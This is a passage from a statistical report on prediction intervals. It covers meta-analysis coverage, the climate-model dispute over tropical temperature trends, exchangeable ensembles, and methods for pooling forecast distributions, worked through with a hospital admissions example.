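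Coverage is also less accurate when studies differ in size. When one of ten studies was ten times larger than the others and τ² was half the usual sampling variance, coverage was 84.8%. With 100 studies of mixed sizes and very little heterogeneity, it was 99.3%. Partlett and Riley also tried k − 3 degrees of freedom, but this did not consistently help. They consider the standard interval accurate only when there are at least five studies of similar size and heterogeneity is fairly large (I² above about 30%).

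Nagashima and colleagues simulated 25,000 meta-analyses for each setting. In the set designed to resemble medical studies of odds ratios, the standard interval contained the new effect about 90% of the time. Their own interval stayed close to 95% in nearly every case. Its lowest coverage in that set was 93.6%, for three studies with very little heterogeneity. Noma and Schwarzer also found the standard interval too narrow with few studies. Their method generally matched or exceeded the earlier method's coverage, sometimes going above 95%, and its intervals were slightly wider.

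Kronthaler and Held compared versions of their method that treated τ² differently. The version that used a single estimate typically failed to reach 95% coverage, while versions that allowed for uncertainty in τ² usually reached it with more than three studies. Across all these simulations, the standard formula's main fault is its reliance on one value of τ², which a larger multiplier only partly corrects.

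Even a method with the right average coverage can produce individual intervals that cover far too few true effects. The method of Nagashima and colleagues produced the five-study intervals described earlier, a few of which covered only 20 to 60% of true effects. Matrai and colleagues found a similar problem with the standard formula when heterogeneity was low, even with 30 studies. A cluster of its intervals covered only about 40% of true effects because the estimate of τ² was zero.

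Seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine illustrate the consequences. On average, the drug improved scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.57 points more than placebo, with a confidence interval from 2.17 to 4.97. Nagashima and colleagues' method gave a prediction interval from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.94. In simulations of similar meta-analyses, that method's average coverage was about 94%, but half of its intervals covered about 99% or more. The other methods averaged 80 to 90%. A reader with only one interval can't tell whether it is one of the many that are too wide or one of the few that are far too narrow.

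Ten exact forecasts are easier to work with than seven small trials, but their standard deviation can still be too low by chance. In one out of ten such sets, it will be at least 32% too low. The prediction interval then covers at most 89% of models, and less if the mean is also off.

Researchers disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Nagashima and colleagues consider their method usable with three, and Cochrane's handbook encourages prediction intervals from five if the small studies show no signs of bias. Matrai and colleagues advise against presenting a prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. The lower thresholds are defensible for someone who will use many intervals and needs them to be right on average, but Matrai and colleagues have the stronger case when a decision depends on a single interval. With very few studies,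 it may be better to show the individual results without a summary.

### A prior for τ

In their Bayesian analysis of the set-shifting studies, Higgins and colleagues used a prior that treated all positive values of τ as equally likely. The posterior median of τ² was 0.023, but the 95% credible interval extended from almost zero to 0.196. Their interval for a new study, −0.12 to 0.84, is nearly the same as the −0.13 to 0.85 that Nagashima and colleagues later obtained without a prior. Both are wider than the standard interval.

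For the ten hospital models, the standard uninformative prior again gives 8.0 to 22.0, the same as the frequentist interval. A prior that makes all values of the models' standard deviation equally likely gives 7.4 to 22.6. With only ten forecasts, even the choice between two supposedly neutral priors visibly changes the interval, and it would matter more with four.

An informative prior can help if it comes from relevant experience. Suppose the planner knows that the standard deviation of similar models' forecasts was about 2 in past weeks, and she gives this knowledge a weight of 20 degrees of freedom, compared with 9 for the present forecasts. The combined estimate of the variance is (20 × 4 + 78) / 29 = 5.45, and the interval for an eleventh model narrows to 10.0 to 20.0. If the true standard deviation is larger this week than in past weeks, that interval will be too narrow.

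Partlett and Riley suggest a Bayesian approach, with a prior based on earlier meta-analyses, when the standard formula does poorly. This approach doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for each interval. Noma and Schwarzer note that with few studies, the coverage of Bayesian intervals over repeated use can depend on the prior and may be unsatisfactory.

### The shape of the distribution

All the intervals so far assume that true effects, or models' forecasts, follow a normal distribution. This assumption matters less for an average of many studies because, by the central limit theorem, averages tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the individual values. The theorem does not apply to a single new value. Jackson and White point out that the assumption concerns a hypothetical study, so nobody can test it directly.

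Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval without the assumption, because at least 95% of any distribution with a finite variance lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. Higgins and colleagues call the resulting intervals impractically wide. For the ten studies with τ² of 7.67, the interval would be about 2.6 to 27.4, even without allowing for error in the mean.

If the forecasts are exact and the eleventh model is exchangeable with the other ten, its forecast is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven. The chance that it will be neither the lowest nor the highest is 9/11, so the range of the other ten forecasts, from 10 to 20, is an 82% prediction interval whatever the shape of the distribution. The planner would need 39 models for a 95% interval of this kind.

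Departures from normality often have little effect on average coverage. In simulations by Matrai and colleagues, average coverage was much the same for skewed and two-peaked distributions as for normal ones. But an interval can have the right coverage overall and still miss mostly on one side. A planner worried about running out of beds would want to know whether most misses were above the upper limit. Kronthaler and Held address part of this problem by allowing the interval to be asymmetric when the study results are skewed, but their method still assumes that the true effects are normally distributed.

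The distribution of forecasts from hospital models could easily have two peaks. If half the models included norovirus and half did not, the forecasts might cluster around 12 and 18. A single interval centred on 15 would not show this split, and the planner would learn more by asking whether the models should include norovirus.

### True effects, study results and patients

The interval of Higgins and colleagues is for the true effect in a new study. An interval for the result that the study reports also needs the study's sampling variance, v, under the square root:

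m ± t × √(τ² + SE² + v)

For the ten studies with standard errors of 1, the interval for the true effect was 8.3 to 21.7. The interval for the new study's result would be 7.9 to 22.1 if that study also had a standard error of 1, and 5.3 to 24.7 if it had a standard error of 3. A researcher planning a trial might need the interval for the result, but a doctor deciding how to treat patients is usually more interested in the true effect.

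For a doctor who works where one of the existing studies took place, the best estimate combines that study's result with the pooled mean, and it is more informative than either interval. In the invented example, the estimate for the study with a result of 20 would be 19.4, only slightly closer to the mean, because the study's sampling variance is small compared with τ². van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, explain how to put an interval around such an estimate. They found that the interval's coverage was substantially too low when τ² was small but not negligible.

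None of these intervals describes what will happen to an individual patient. In the nasal polyps trials, symptom scores averaged about half a standard deviation lower on steroids than on placebo (a difference of −0.51). Scores still varied within each group, and a range covering 95% of the patients in a group would be about four standard deviations wide if their scores were normally distributed. The prediction interval for the treatment effect does not include this variation.

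### Sampling variance and a model's own variance

The same limit applies to the hospital models. The interval from 8.0 to 22.0 is for the central forecast of an eleventh model and leaves out the variation in admissions around that forecast. Most models also give a range for admissions, but it would be a serious mistake to treat that range like a study's standard error, as someone used to meta-analysis might.

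Suppose each of the ten models gives a distribution for admissions with a standard deviation of 3 around its central forecast. The corresponding variance, 9, describes how much admissions may vary under that model. If the planner enters 3 as the standard error in meta-analysis software, the program subtracts 9 from the observed variance of 8.67, gets a negative number, and sets τ² to zero. The "prediction interval" is then 12.8 to 17.2, the same as for the imprecise studies above. Four of the ten central forecasts lie outside it. It is also much narrower than any single model's 95% range for admissions, which would extend about 5.9 on either side of the central forecast if the distribution were normal.

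The subtraction is right for studies because sampling error adds to the spread between their results. A model's own variance does not move its central forecast, so there is nothing to subtract from the disagreement between models. For example, a model that forecasts 15 with a standard deviation of 3 still forecasts 15 when rerun on the same data. To get an interval for admissions, the planner has to add the models' own variance to their disagreement, as the section on combining the two explains.

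Some models have an error that resembles sampling error. If a model estimates its central forecast from a small number of random simulations, a second run will give a slightly different result. The planner can measure this noise by running the model several times. She can then subtract its variance from the variance between the models' forecasts to estimate how much the models would differ without it. But she should leave it in when predicting an eleventh model's forecast, which will contain such noise too.

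Estimates of an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of people an infected person infects, are harder to classify. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* describes how the UK government published a figure based on estimates from several modelling groups during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who combined the estimates treated them as independent expert "opinions", because the groups used different model structures and data and had limited contact with one another. Nobody observes the reproduction number directly, so a group's range around its estimate partly reflects sampling error in the data. But if two groups use the same case counts, a chance rise in those counts moves both estimates in the same direction and adds little to the difference between them. Subtracting the full sampling variance would then make τ² too small.

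## When the wrong interval is used: climate models and tropical temperature trends

Climate models predict that when the tropics warm, the air several kilometres up warms more than the surface. Early satellite and balloon records showed little sign of this, which critics took as evidence against the models. In 2007 David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer published *A comparison of tropical temperature trends with model predictions*, which compared 22 climate models with the records and concluded that "models and observations disagree to a statistically significant extent".

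For the lower troposphere, roughly the lowest eight kilometres of the atmosphere, the models' average trend was 0.214 °C per decade. Douglass and colleagues put a band of two standard errors (±0.040) around it, from 0.174 to 0.254. Two research groups had estimated the real trend from satellite measurements, using different corrections, and got 0.053 and 0.151. Both values lie below the band.

### From the standard error back to the spread

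The band is an interval for the pooled mean. Douglass and colleagues calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the models' trends by √21, one fewer than the number of models under the root. Reversing the calculation gives the standard deviation:

0.020 × √21 = 0.092

With 22 models the multiplier is 2.08, so the 95% prediction interval for one more model is:

0.214 ± 2.08 × √(0.092² + 0.020²) = 0.214 ± 0.196

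This interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 and contains both satellite trends. The lower trend is 1.7 standard deviations below the models' average, which is low but not extraordinary.

RealClimate's *Tropical tropospheric trends* (2007), a post on a blog by climate scientists, made this objection within days. With thousands of simulations, the standard error would be so small that hardly any single simulation would fall inside the band, and the real world has only one trend. In the post's example of 49 runs from 18 models, the trends ranged from −0.07 to 0.426, and the middle 80% lay between 0.036 and 0.35. The formula that Douglass and colleagues used would have given a band of only ±0.06 around the mean of 0.185.

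They also described the band slightly wrongly, expecting the mean from a repeat of the 22-model exercise to fall inside it with 95% probability. The correct probability is about 83%, as in the earlier example of two studies. This error matters much less than using the band to judge a single observed trend.

Douglass and colleagues cited published estimates of measurement error for the satellite trends, all below 0.1 °C per decade. Allowing for an error of that size could bring the higher satellite trend within the band but not the lower one, since 0.053 plus 0.1 is only 0.153. These estimates don't include the effect of the weather in those particular years, which would remain even if the satellites had measured every temperature exactly.

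### Weather noise in a single trend

Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008) published a formal reply a year later, *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*. They distinguish the *forced* trend, produced by greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, from the natural variability on top of it. In the tropics, most of the year-to-year variability comes from El Niño, an irregular warming of the Pacific. An El Niño near the start of a 20-year record lowers the trend, and one near the end raises it.

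Five runs of a Japanese model show how large the effect can be. The runs had the same physics and outside influences and differed only in their starting conditions. Their trends for 1979 to 1999 were 0.042, 0.277, 0.348, 0.362 and 0.371. If the real climate behaved exactly like this model, satellites could have recorded any of these values.

Santer and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the observed trend from the scatter of monthly temperatures around the trend line. Warm months tend to follow warm months, so the 252 months from 1979 to 1999 contain much less information than 252 independent values would. With r for the correlation between one month's departure from the line and the next month's, the effective number is:

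252 × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

In one of the satellite records, r was 0.884, which leaves about 16 independent values and makes the standard error more than four times larger. After this correction, the standard errors of the two satellite trends were 0.132 and 0.138, both more than six times the standard error of the models' mean. The band therefore left out the main uncertainty in the comparison.

They then compared each satellite trend with each of 49 model runs, allowing for the noise in both. At the 5% level, one run differed significantly from the lower satellite trend and none from the higher one. Chance alone would produce two or three such differences in 49 independent comparisons.

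### A test that fails more often with more models

Santer and colleagues also tried the original test on artificial data in which no real difference existed. They generated 19 random temperature series from one statistical process, treated one as the observations and the other 18 as models, and applied the test. They used each series in turn as the observations and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such cases, but this one found a difference in 65% of them, and in 84% when they used 100 series.

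The interval formulas from the earlier sections explain these figures. If trends have variance σ², the difference between one trend and the mean of n others has variance σ² + σ²/n. The test uses only σ²/n, which is too small by a factor of n + 1. With 18 models, the standard deviation of the difference is therefore √19, or about 4.4, times the standard error used in the test. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is then only 0.45 standard deviations of the difference, and if the differences are normally distributed, the test gives a false alarm 65% of the time. With 99 models, the threshold falls to 0.196 standard deviations and the false alarm rate rises to 84%. With 999 models, the rate would reach 95%.

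### The modified test and an objection to it

The test that Santer and colleagues proposed instead adds the uncertainty of the observed trend but keeps the standard error of the models' mean:

d = (m − b) / √(s²/n + SE²)

Here m is the models' mean trend, b the observed trend, s the standard deviation between models, n the number of models and SE the standard error of the observed trend. They used 19 models with a mean trend of 0.215. Their satellite trends differed slightly from those in the 2007 paper because the data and the period had changed.

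| **Satellite trend (°C per decade)** | **Original test** | **Modified test** |
|---|---|---|
| 0.166 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.060 | 7.16 | 1.11 |

Values above about 2 are significant at the 5% level, so both differences disappear under the modified test.

The paper criticises the use of s/√n but keeps it in the modified test because that test is about the forced trends. Its hypothesis is that the average forced trend over many models like these equals the forced trend in the real world. If that is true, m and b can differ only because of the error in estimating the models' average from 19 models and the weather noise in the observed trend. The formula includes both. On the artificial data, the test's rejection rate was within one or two percentage points of the intended rate.

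But the artificial series were all built with the same underlying trend, so their average was bound to approach it. Real models have different forced trends. For instance, only nine of the 19 models included some representation of the El Chichón and Pinatubo eruptions, and roughly half left out stratospheric ozone depletion. There is no obvious reason why their average should be exactly right.

This weakness had little effect in 2008 because the noise in the observed trend was so large, but it would matter with a longer record. Suppose the standard error of the observed trend fell to 0.02 while the models' forced trends still differed with a standard deviation of 0.092. The modified test would then reject any difference larger than about 0.06 between the models' mean and the observed trend. More than half of the models would fail if their own trends replaced the observed one. A test of whether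 reality could be another model would need to replace s²/n in the formula with s² + s²/n.

### Is reality at the centre of the models?

Behind the choice between s²/n and s² + s²/n is a disagreement about how models relate to the real world. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, write the two positions as formulas. With T for the truth and mᵢ for the result of model i, the *truth-centred* view is:

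mᵢ = T + eᵢ

Each model equals the truth plus an error of its own, and the errors average to zero over many models. The alternative is that reality is exchangeable with the models:

mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + e

On the *exchangeable* view, M is the centre of the distribution that the models come from, and the truth differs from M by an amount e that is typically as large as the models' own differences from M. The average of infinitely many models would be M, which still differs from the truth by e.

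In the hospital example, the two views give very different chances that admissions will fall between the third-lowest forecast, 1,300 patients, and the third-highest, 1,700. If the ten forecasts scatter independently around the number of admissions, each is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that at least three are too low and at least three too high is then the same as that of getting three to seven heads in ten coin tosses, so the planner could be 89% confident in the range. If admissions are instead exchangeable with the forecasts, they are equally likely to fall into any of the 11 gaps below, between and above the ten forecasts. Five of those gaps lie between 1,300 and 1,700, so the chance is 45%.

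In *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble*, Annan (2010) applies the same reasoning to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He uses the CMIP3 collection of models from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The truth-centred view gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.4 °C, and the exchangeable view gives 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Annan calls the narrow interval absurd. He considers the wide one reasonable but partly a matter of luck, because outliers determine its ends in such a small sample.

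He also argues that nobody could produce models that scatter evenly around the truth without knowing where the truth is. If models did scatter that way, climate scientists could make nearly perfect predictions by building more models and averaging them, without learning anything new about the climate. The exchangeable view makes the weaker assumption that modellers' choices reflect their uncertain beliefs, and that their uncertainty matches the size of their errors. If so, the models will centre on the average belief, and reality will be about as far from that centre as a typical model is.

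One reader of Annan's article pointed out that observations contain natural variability, so they could differ from the models' mean even if the truth-centred view were correct. Annan replied that the evidence came mostly from averages over many years, in which natural variability is small compared with the models' errors. The reader's point is strong for a 20-year trend in the tropics, and it counts against Douglass and colleagues whichever view is right, because the two views differ only about the forced part of the trend. The observed trend also contains one random draw of weather noise, just as each model run does, so it should not be expected to fall within a standard error of the mean.

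### Why averaging stops helping

Knutti and colleagues tested the truth-centred view in 2010 by averaging larger and larger groups of CMIP3 models and comparing each average with observations of the present climate. If the models' errors were independent, the error of the average would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models. Instead it levelled off at more than half the error of a single model. They concluded that the models were not independent and shared biases, which raised the worry that the whole collection was too narrow.

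Annan and Hargreaves agree that the result rules out the truth-centred view, but they expect the error to level off like this even when models share no faults. On the exchangeable view, the error of the mean of n models has variance σ² + σ²/n, which falls from 2σ² for one model towards σ² as n grows. Averaging more models therefore cannot reduce the typical error below 1/√2, or about 71%, of a single model's.

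On the exchangeable view, the errors of any two models have a correlation of exactly 0.5, because both errors include the distance between the truth and M. Putting r = 0.5 into the earlier formula for the mean of correlated models gives the same result as the exchangeable view. So correlated errors alone don't show that the models are too similar. If the correlation is well above 0.5, reality tends to be further from the centre than a typical model is, and the spread of the models is too narrow for predicting reality. If the correlation is below 0.5, the spread is too wide.

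Copied code and shared assumptions can raise the correlation. *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, says that agreement between models indicates robustness only to the extent that the models are independent.

Some readers may find it puzzling that the average of many models usually beats the individual models if reality isn't at the centre. Annan and Hargreaves explain this with an identity that holds for any set of models:

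average squared error of the models = spread of the models + squared error of their mean

Suppose 1,800 patients come to the city's hospitals. In hundreds, the squared error of the pooled mean is (18 − 15)² = 9. The spread, which here is the models' average squared distance from the mean, is 78/10 = 7.8, so the ten models' squared errors average 9 + 7.8 = 16.8. The mean's squared error is smaller than the models' average wherever the outcome falls, so its good record is no evidence that the models are centred on the truth.

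### Rank histograms

A *rank histogram* tests the exchangeable view directly. It takes three steps.

1. For one observed quantity, such as the average temperature at one place, sort the models' values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the observation's rank among them. With 20 models there are 21 possible ranks.
3. Repeat this for many places or quantities and count how often each rank occurs.

If the observations are exchangeable with the models, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is roughly flat. A histogram that is high at both ends and low in the middle means that observations fall outside the models' range too often, so the models are too close together. A dome-shaped histogram means that observations fall near the middle too often, so the models are spread too widely. A histogram with most ranks on one side indicates a bias.

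Annan reports that the rank histograms for surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure at sea level in CMIP3 were slightly domed. The departure from flatness was statistically significant but small, and it suggested that the models' spread was a little too wide. On this evidence, the interval for a new model would also have been a fair or even cautious interval for reality. Collections made by changing the settings of a single model did less well in later tests because their range was too narrow for some quantities.

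A map of the world has thousands of points, but neighbouring points have similar errors. Annan and Hargreaves estimate that the temperature maps varied in only about 4.6 independent ways, the rainfall maps in 7.5 and the pressure maps in 3.4. A histogram based on thousands of points can therefore look much more conclusive than it is.

The histograms also describe the present climate, which developers can see while they build their models. For this reason, Sanderson and Knutti expect errors in simulations of the past and present to be smaller than errors in projections. Adjusting models to match present observations pulls them towards the truth, but there are no observations of the climate of 2100 to match. A collection of models could therefore be close to truth-centred for today's temperatures and exchangeable, or worse, for future warming. Annan and Hargreaves partly answer this by reporting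 that the exchangeable view also fitted the climate of the last ice age, which was outside the data used to develop the models. But Annan accepts that the histograms don't show that predictions of the future are good. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan defend broad predictions, such as global warming of about 2 to 4 °C over this century and faster warming over land than over oceans, but find little evidence that predictions for small areas are trustworthy.

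### What happens as models are added

The two views give very different intervals for the real trend. The table uses the spread of 0.092 from the 2007 comparison and, for simplicity, treats all of it as differences between the models' forced trends. Each entry is the distance from the mean to either end of a 95% interval, in °C per decade.

| **Number of models** | **Truth-centred view** | **Exchangeable view** |
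|---|---|---|
| 22 | ±0.041 | ±0.196 |
| 100 | ±0.018 | ±0.183 |
| 1,000 | ±0.006 | ±0.181 |

If the truth-centred view were right, a thousand models would fix the trend to within a hundredth of a degree per decade. On the exchangeable view, going from 22 models to a thousand would narrow the interval by only 8%, though it would show the interval's shape much better. The evidence from CMIP3 favours the exchangeable view as a starting point. An analyst who prefers the truth-centred interval would need to show that averages of such models had come as close to past outcomes as that interval implies.

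### When the interval contains the observation

The interval from 0.02 to 0.41 contains both satellite trends, but it is wide enough to contain trends that differ by a factor of ten, so this agreement is weak evidence for the models. RealClimate noted the same limitation in its own analysis and did not present the comparison as proof that the models matched the data.

The modified test has the same limitation. Because the observed trend has a standard error of 0.132 °C per decade, the test could not reject any set of models whose mean was within about 0.29 of the satellite value of 0.166. A set of 19 models would have passed with an average trend of either zero or 0.45 °C per decade.

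Poor models can help a collection pass a consistency test by widening its range. A reader of the RealClimate article objected that the range would cover almost any observation if it included enough unrealistic simulations. In reply, a RealClimate author kept only the nine models whose surface warming was close to the observed warming. At a height of about five or six kilometres, this narrowed the two-standard-deviation range of modelled trends from 0.23 ± 0.22 to 0.17 ± 0.076. The trend from a balloon record had been inside the wider range and was now just outside the narrower one, although the uncertainties still overlapped.

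Santer and colleagues also made a more demanding comparison that removes some of the noise. El Niño warms both the sea surface and the air above it, so they subtracted one from the other and tested the trend in the difference. This reduced the standard error from about 0.13 to less than 0.04 in most cases, and the result then depended on which satellite record they used. With the record that showed more warming, the modified test found no significant difference from the models for any of four surface datasets. With the other record, it found a significant difference for all four, and between 31% and 88% of individual model runs differed significantly from the observations. Santer and colleagues thought the record with more warming was more reliable, partly because it agreed better with newer balloon data, but they did not consider the matter settled.

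Longer records and newer models have not removed the discrepancy. *The vertical profile of recent tropical temperature trends* (Mitchell et al., 2020) compared CMIP6 models with balloon data and other records for 1979 to 2014. It again found that the models warmed too much in the tropical troposphere, and linked this to excess warming at the surface. Natural variability within single models accounted for about half of the standard deviation between models, so over this longer period a good part of the spread came from real differences between them.

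In *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming*, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2021) examined warming in the middle of the tropical troposphere from 1979 to 2018. The models' average trend was about twice the observed one, and 13% of the CMIP6 runs had trends within the range of the satellite records. Those runs tended to have little warming in the central and eastern Pacific, as the real ocean did. They conclude that natural variability is large enough to explain the difference. The models may instead get the Pacific's response to greenhouse gases wrong, and the runs that match the satellites can't rule that out.

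## Combining the models' own uncertainty with their disagreement

Many forecasting models give a probability for every possible outcome, whereas a climate run produces a single trend. Each model's distribution has its own variance, so an interval for the outcome must account for both these variances and the models' disagreement. Forecasters commonly use two methods to do this, and for the ten hospital models one gives an interval about 70% wider than the other.

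Suppose each of the ten models gives a normal distribution for next week's admissions, with a standard deviation of 2 (200 patients) around its central forecast.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

The *linear pool*, or linear opinion pool, averages the models' probabilities at each number of patients.

1. Choose a number of patients, such as 1,800.
2. Find each model's probability that admissions will be no higher than this. It is 16% for the model that forecasts 2,000, 50% for the one that forecasts 1,800, and nearly 100% for the one that forecasts 1,000.
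3. Average the ten probabilities. The result is 80%.
4. Repeat this for other numbers. The 95% interval runs from the number where the average probability is 2.5% to the number where it is 97.5%.

For the ten models, the interval is 8.3 to 21.7, or 830 to 2,170 patients. A computer can produce the same distribution by picking one of the models at random, drawing a number of admissions from that model's distribution, and repeating this many times.

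*Quantile averaging*, also known as the Vincent average, averages the models' values at each probability.

1. Choose a probability, such as 97.5%.
2. Find the number of patients that each model gives a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. It is 3.9 above the model's central forecast, so it ranges from 13.9 to 23.9.
3. Average the ten numbers. The result is 18.9.
4. Repeat this for other probabilities.

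The 95% interval from quantile averaging is 11.1 to 18.9. Both methods give a mean of 15, but they give very different probabilities for rare events. If the city has room for 2,000 patients, the chance that more will come is 7.6% under the linear pool and 0.6% under quantile averaging.

### Where the difference comes from

Let mᵢ be the mean of model i, vᵢ its own variance, wᵢ its weight and M the pooled mean. A value drawn from model i equals mᵢ + e, where e averages zero and has variance vᵢ. The squared distance of that value from the pooled mean is:

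(mᵢ − M)² + 2(mᵢ − M)e + e²

The middle term averages zero, so the average squared distance is (mᵢ − M)² + vᵢ. The linear pool mixes values from all the models, which gives:

variance of the linear pool = Σwᵢvᵢ + Σwᵢ(mᵢ − M)²

The first sum is the average of the models' own variances, and the second is their disagreement. With equal weights, disagreement among the ten models is 78/10 = 7.8. (The earlier figure of 8.67 was an estimate for a wider population of models, while the pool describes only these ten.) The pool's variance is therefore 4 + 7.8 = 11.8. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out the awkward consequence that diversity, the usual reason for combining models, also widens the pooled forecast.

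Suppose that model i has a normal distribution with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. Its value at a given probability is mᵢ + z × sᵢ, where z depends only on the probability and is 1.96 for 97.5%. Quantile averaging takes the average of these values across the models, which is M + z × (average of the sᵢ). The combined distribution is therefore normal, with mean M and a standard deviation equal to the models' average standard deviation. Its spread doesn't depend on how much the central forecasts disagree. If the ten central forecasts ran from 5 to 25 instead of 10 to 20 and still averaged 15, the interval would still be 11.1 to 18.9.

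Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, combine two normal distributions, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 and the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Quantile averaging gives a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. The linear pool has two peaks, near 100 and 120, and its standard deviation is 12.7 by the formula above. For distributions that are not normal, the variance under quantile averaging has no general formula, but it is never larger than the linear pool's.

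### Noise or real alternatives

Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice of method should depend on why the models differ. If every model imperfectly estimates the same distribution, and the differences behave like sampling error, quantile averaging is appropriate because high and low forecasts should cancel out. If the models represent different possible futures, their differences are part of the uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps them.

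This reasoning is most useful when nobody can compare the methods on past results. For example, if epidemiologists project what would happen under a vaccination policy that the government never adopts, they cannot check the projection against an actual outcome.

To illustrate the argument, Howerton and colleagues simulated four models of a year-long outbreak in a population of 1,000. Two models assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wears off. With lasting immunity there could be at most 1,000 cases, but if immunity wore off there could be 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool had a peak in each range. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range to which the models gave little probability.

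They compared the methods with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome and favors narrow distributions close to it. The linear pool scored better for 84% of simulated outcomes. But quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes when the methods forecast the highest number of cases in one week. This peak occurs before immunity has time to wear off, so the models differed mainly in how fast the disease spread. When the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better for 71% of outcomes.

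These percentages support the argument's logic but can't show which situation is more common, because the simulated truth was always one of the models' assumptions or their average. Real models usually differ for both reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest that forecasters may need one method within groups of similar models and another between groups. If half the hospital models include norovirus, the planner could average quantiles within each half and then combine the two results in a linear pool. If those results were centred on 12 and 18, each with a standard deviation of 2, the pool's interval would be 8.7 to 21.3. Its distribution would dip at 15, the most likely outcome under quantile averaging of all ten models.

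### Bayesian model averaging

The linear pool is easiest to justify when exactly one of the models is right and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which one of two alternative interpretations applies and the combined probability is a weighted average of the probabilities under each.

Bayesian model averaging uses Bayes' rule to find the weights. The analyst gives each model a prior probability of being the right one and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data observed so far. After rescaling, the products are the models' posterior probabilities, and the forecast is:

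p(y | x) = Σ p(y | model i, x) × p(model i | x)

This is the posterior predictive formula from the start of the report, except that the unknown is now which model is right. It is also a linear pool, so its variance is again the average of the models' own variances plus the disagreement between the models, both weighted by the posterior probabilities.

The method is optimal only if the right model is in the set, as Wu and Griffin note. Suppose one hospital model gives the actual admissions a 20% higher probability each week than its only rival does. After 52 weeks, the ratio of their weights is 1.2^52, or about 13,000 to 1, and the models' disagreement adds almost nothing to the width of the interval. That is reasonable if one of the two models must be right, but if both leave out norovirus, the analyst has only become very confident about which model is less wrong. The weights also adjust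 slowly when conditions change, because they depend on the whole record.

In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) distinguish model averaging from forecast combination. Model averaging is a general term for methods that allow for uncertainty about the model, while forecast combination is a narrower term for combining forecasts to get a better one. Those forecasts can come from single models, experts or model averaging itself. A forecaster who only wants a better forecast can choose the weights that would have scored best on past outcomes. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) calls a linear pool with such weights an optimal prediction pool. Choosing weights this way doesn't require any of the models to be right.

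### A forecaster drawn at random

Economists differ on whether disagreement among forecasters should widen the interval around a combined forecast. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, think that it should. They take the uncertainty of the combined forecast to be that of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the pool. They argue that a policymaker who hears different answers from several experts has reason to be less certain. They also appeal to Bayesian model averaging and point out that central banks' published ranges will lose credibility if they turn out to be too narrow.

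Lahiri and colleagues divide each forecaster's error into three parts: a common part due to shocks that nobody could predict, a part specific to that forecaster, and a bias that they assume fades over time. Averaging many forecasts removes the individual parts, so the error of the average reflects only the common shocks. To keep both the common and individual parts, they average the squared errors of all the forecasters over time and take the square root.

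They apply this standard to the historical ranges that members of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee use as a benchmark. David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip calculated those ranges by averaging the forecasters' typical errors without squaring them first. If two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 3, that method gives 2, while the square root of the average squared error is 2.24. The two methods agree only if all the forecasters are equally accurate.

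The argument relies on an identity that also explained why the average of many climate models beats a typical model. For an outcome Y, a model's error can be split in two:

Y − mᵢ = (Y − M) − (mᵢ − M)

Squaring gives (Y − M)² − 2(Y − M)(mᵢ − M) + (mᵢ − M)². The differences mᵢ − M average zero across the models, so the middle term disappears and:

average squared error of the models = squared error of the pooled mean + disagreement

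Lahiri and colleagues start from the error of the average forecast and add disagreement to reach the uncertainty of a typical forecaster.

### Counting disagreement twice

*Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) uses the same identity to show that the linear pool can be too wide. The result assumes that each model's variance is unbiased, meaning that over many forecasts it equals the model's average squared error.

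1. By assumption, the average own variance equals the expected average squared error of the models.
2. By the identity, that equals the expected squared error of the pooled mean plus the expected disagreement.
3. The expected squared error of the pooled mean is therefore the average own variance *minus* the expected disagreement.
4. The linear pool's variance is the average own variance *plus* disagreement, so on average it is too large by twice the expected disagreement.

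Suppose that the ten hospital models had standard deviations of 4 instead of 2, that their variances were unbiased, and that a disagreement of 7.8 was typical. For the intervals below, also assume that the models' distributions and the error of the pooled mean are normal.

| | **Variance** | **95% interval** |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 16 + 7.8 = 23.8 | 5.5 to 24.5 |
| Average own variance | 16 | 7.2 to 22.8 |
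| Expected squared error of the pooled mean | 16 − 7.8 = 8.2 | 9.4 to 20.6 |

An interval from 9.4 to 20.6 would contain the number of admissions 95% of the time. The linear pool's interval would be too wide, containing the number about 99.9% of the time. The interval from quantile averaging (the middle row) would also be too wide.

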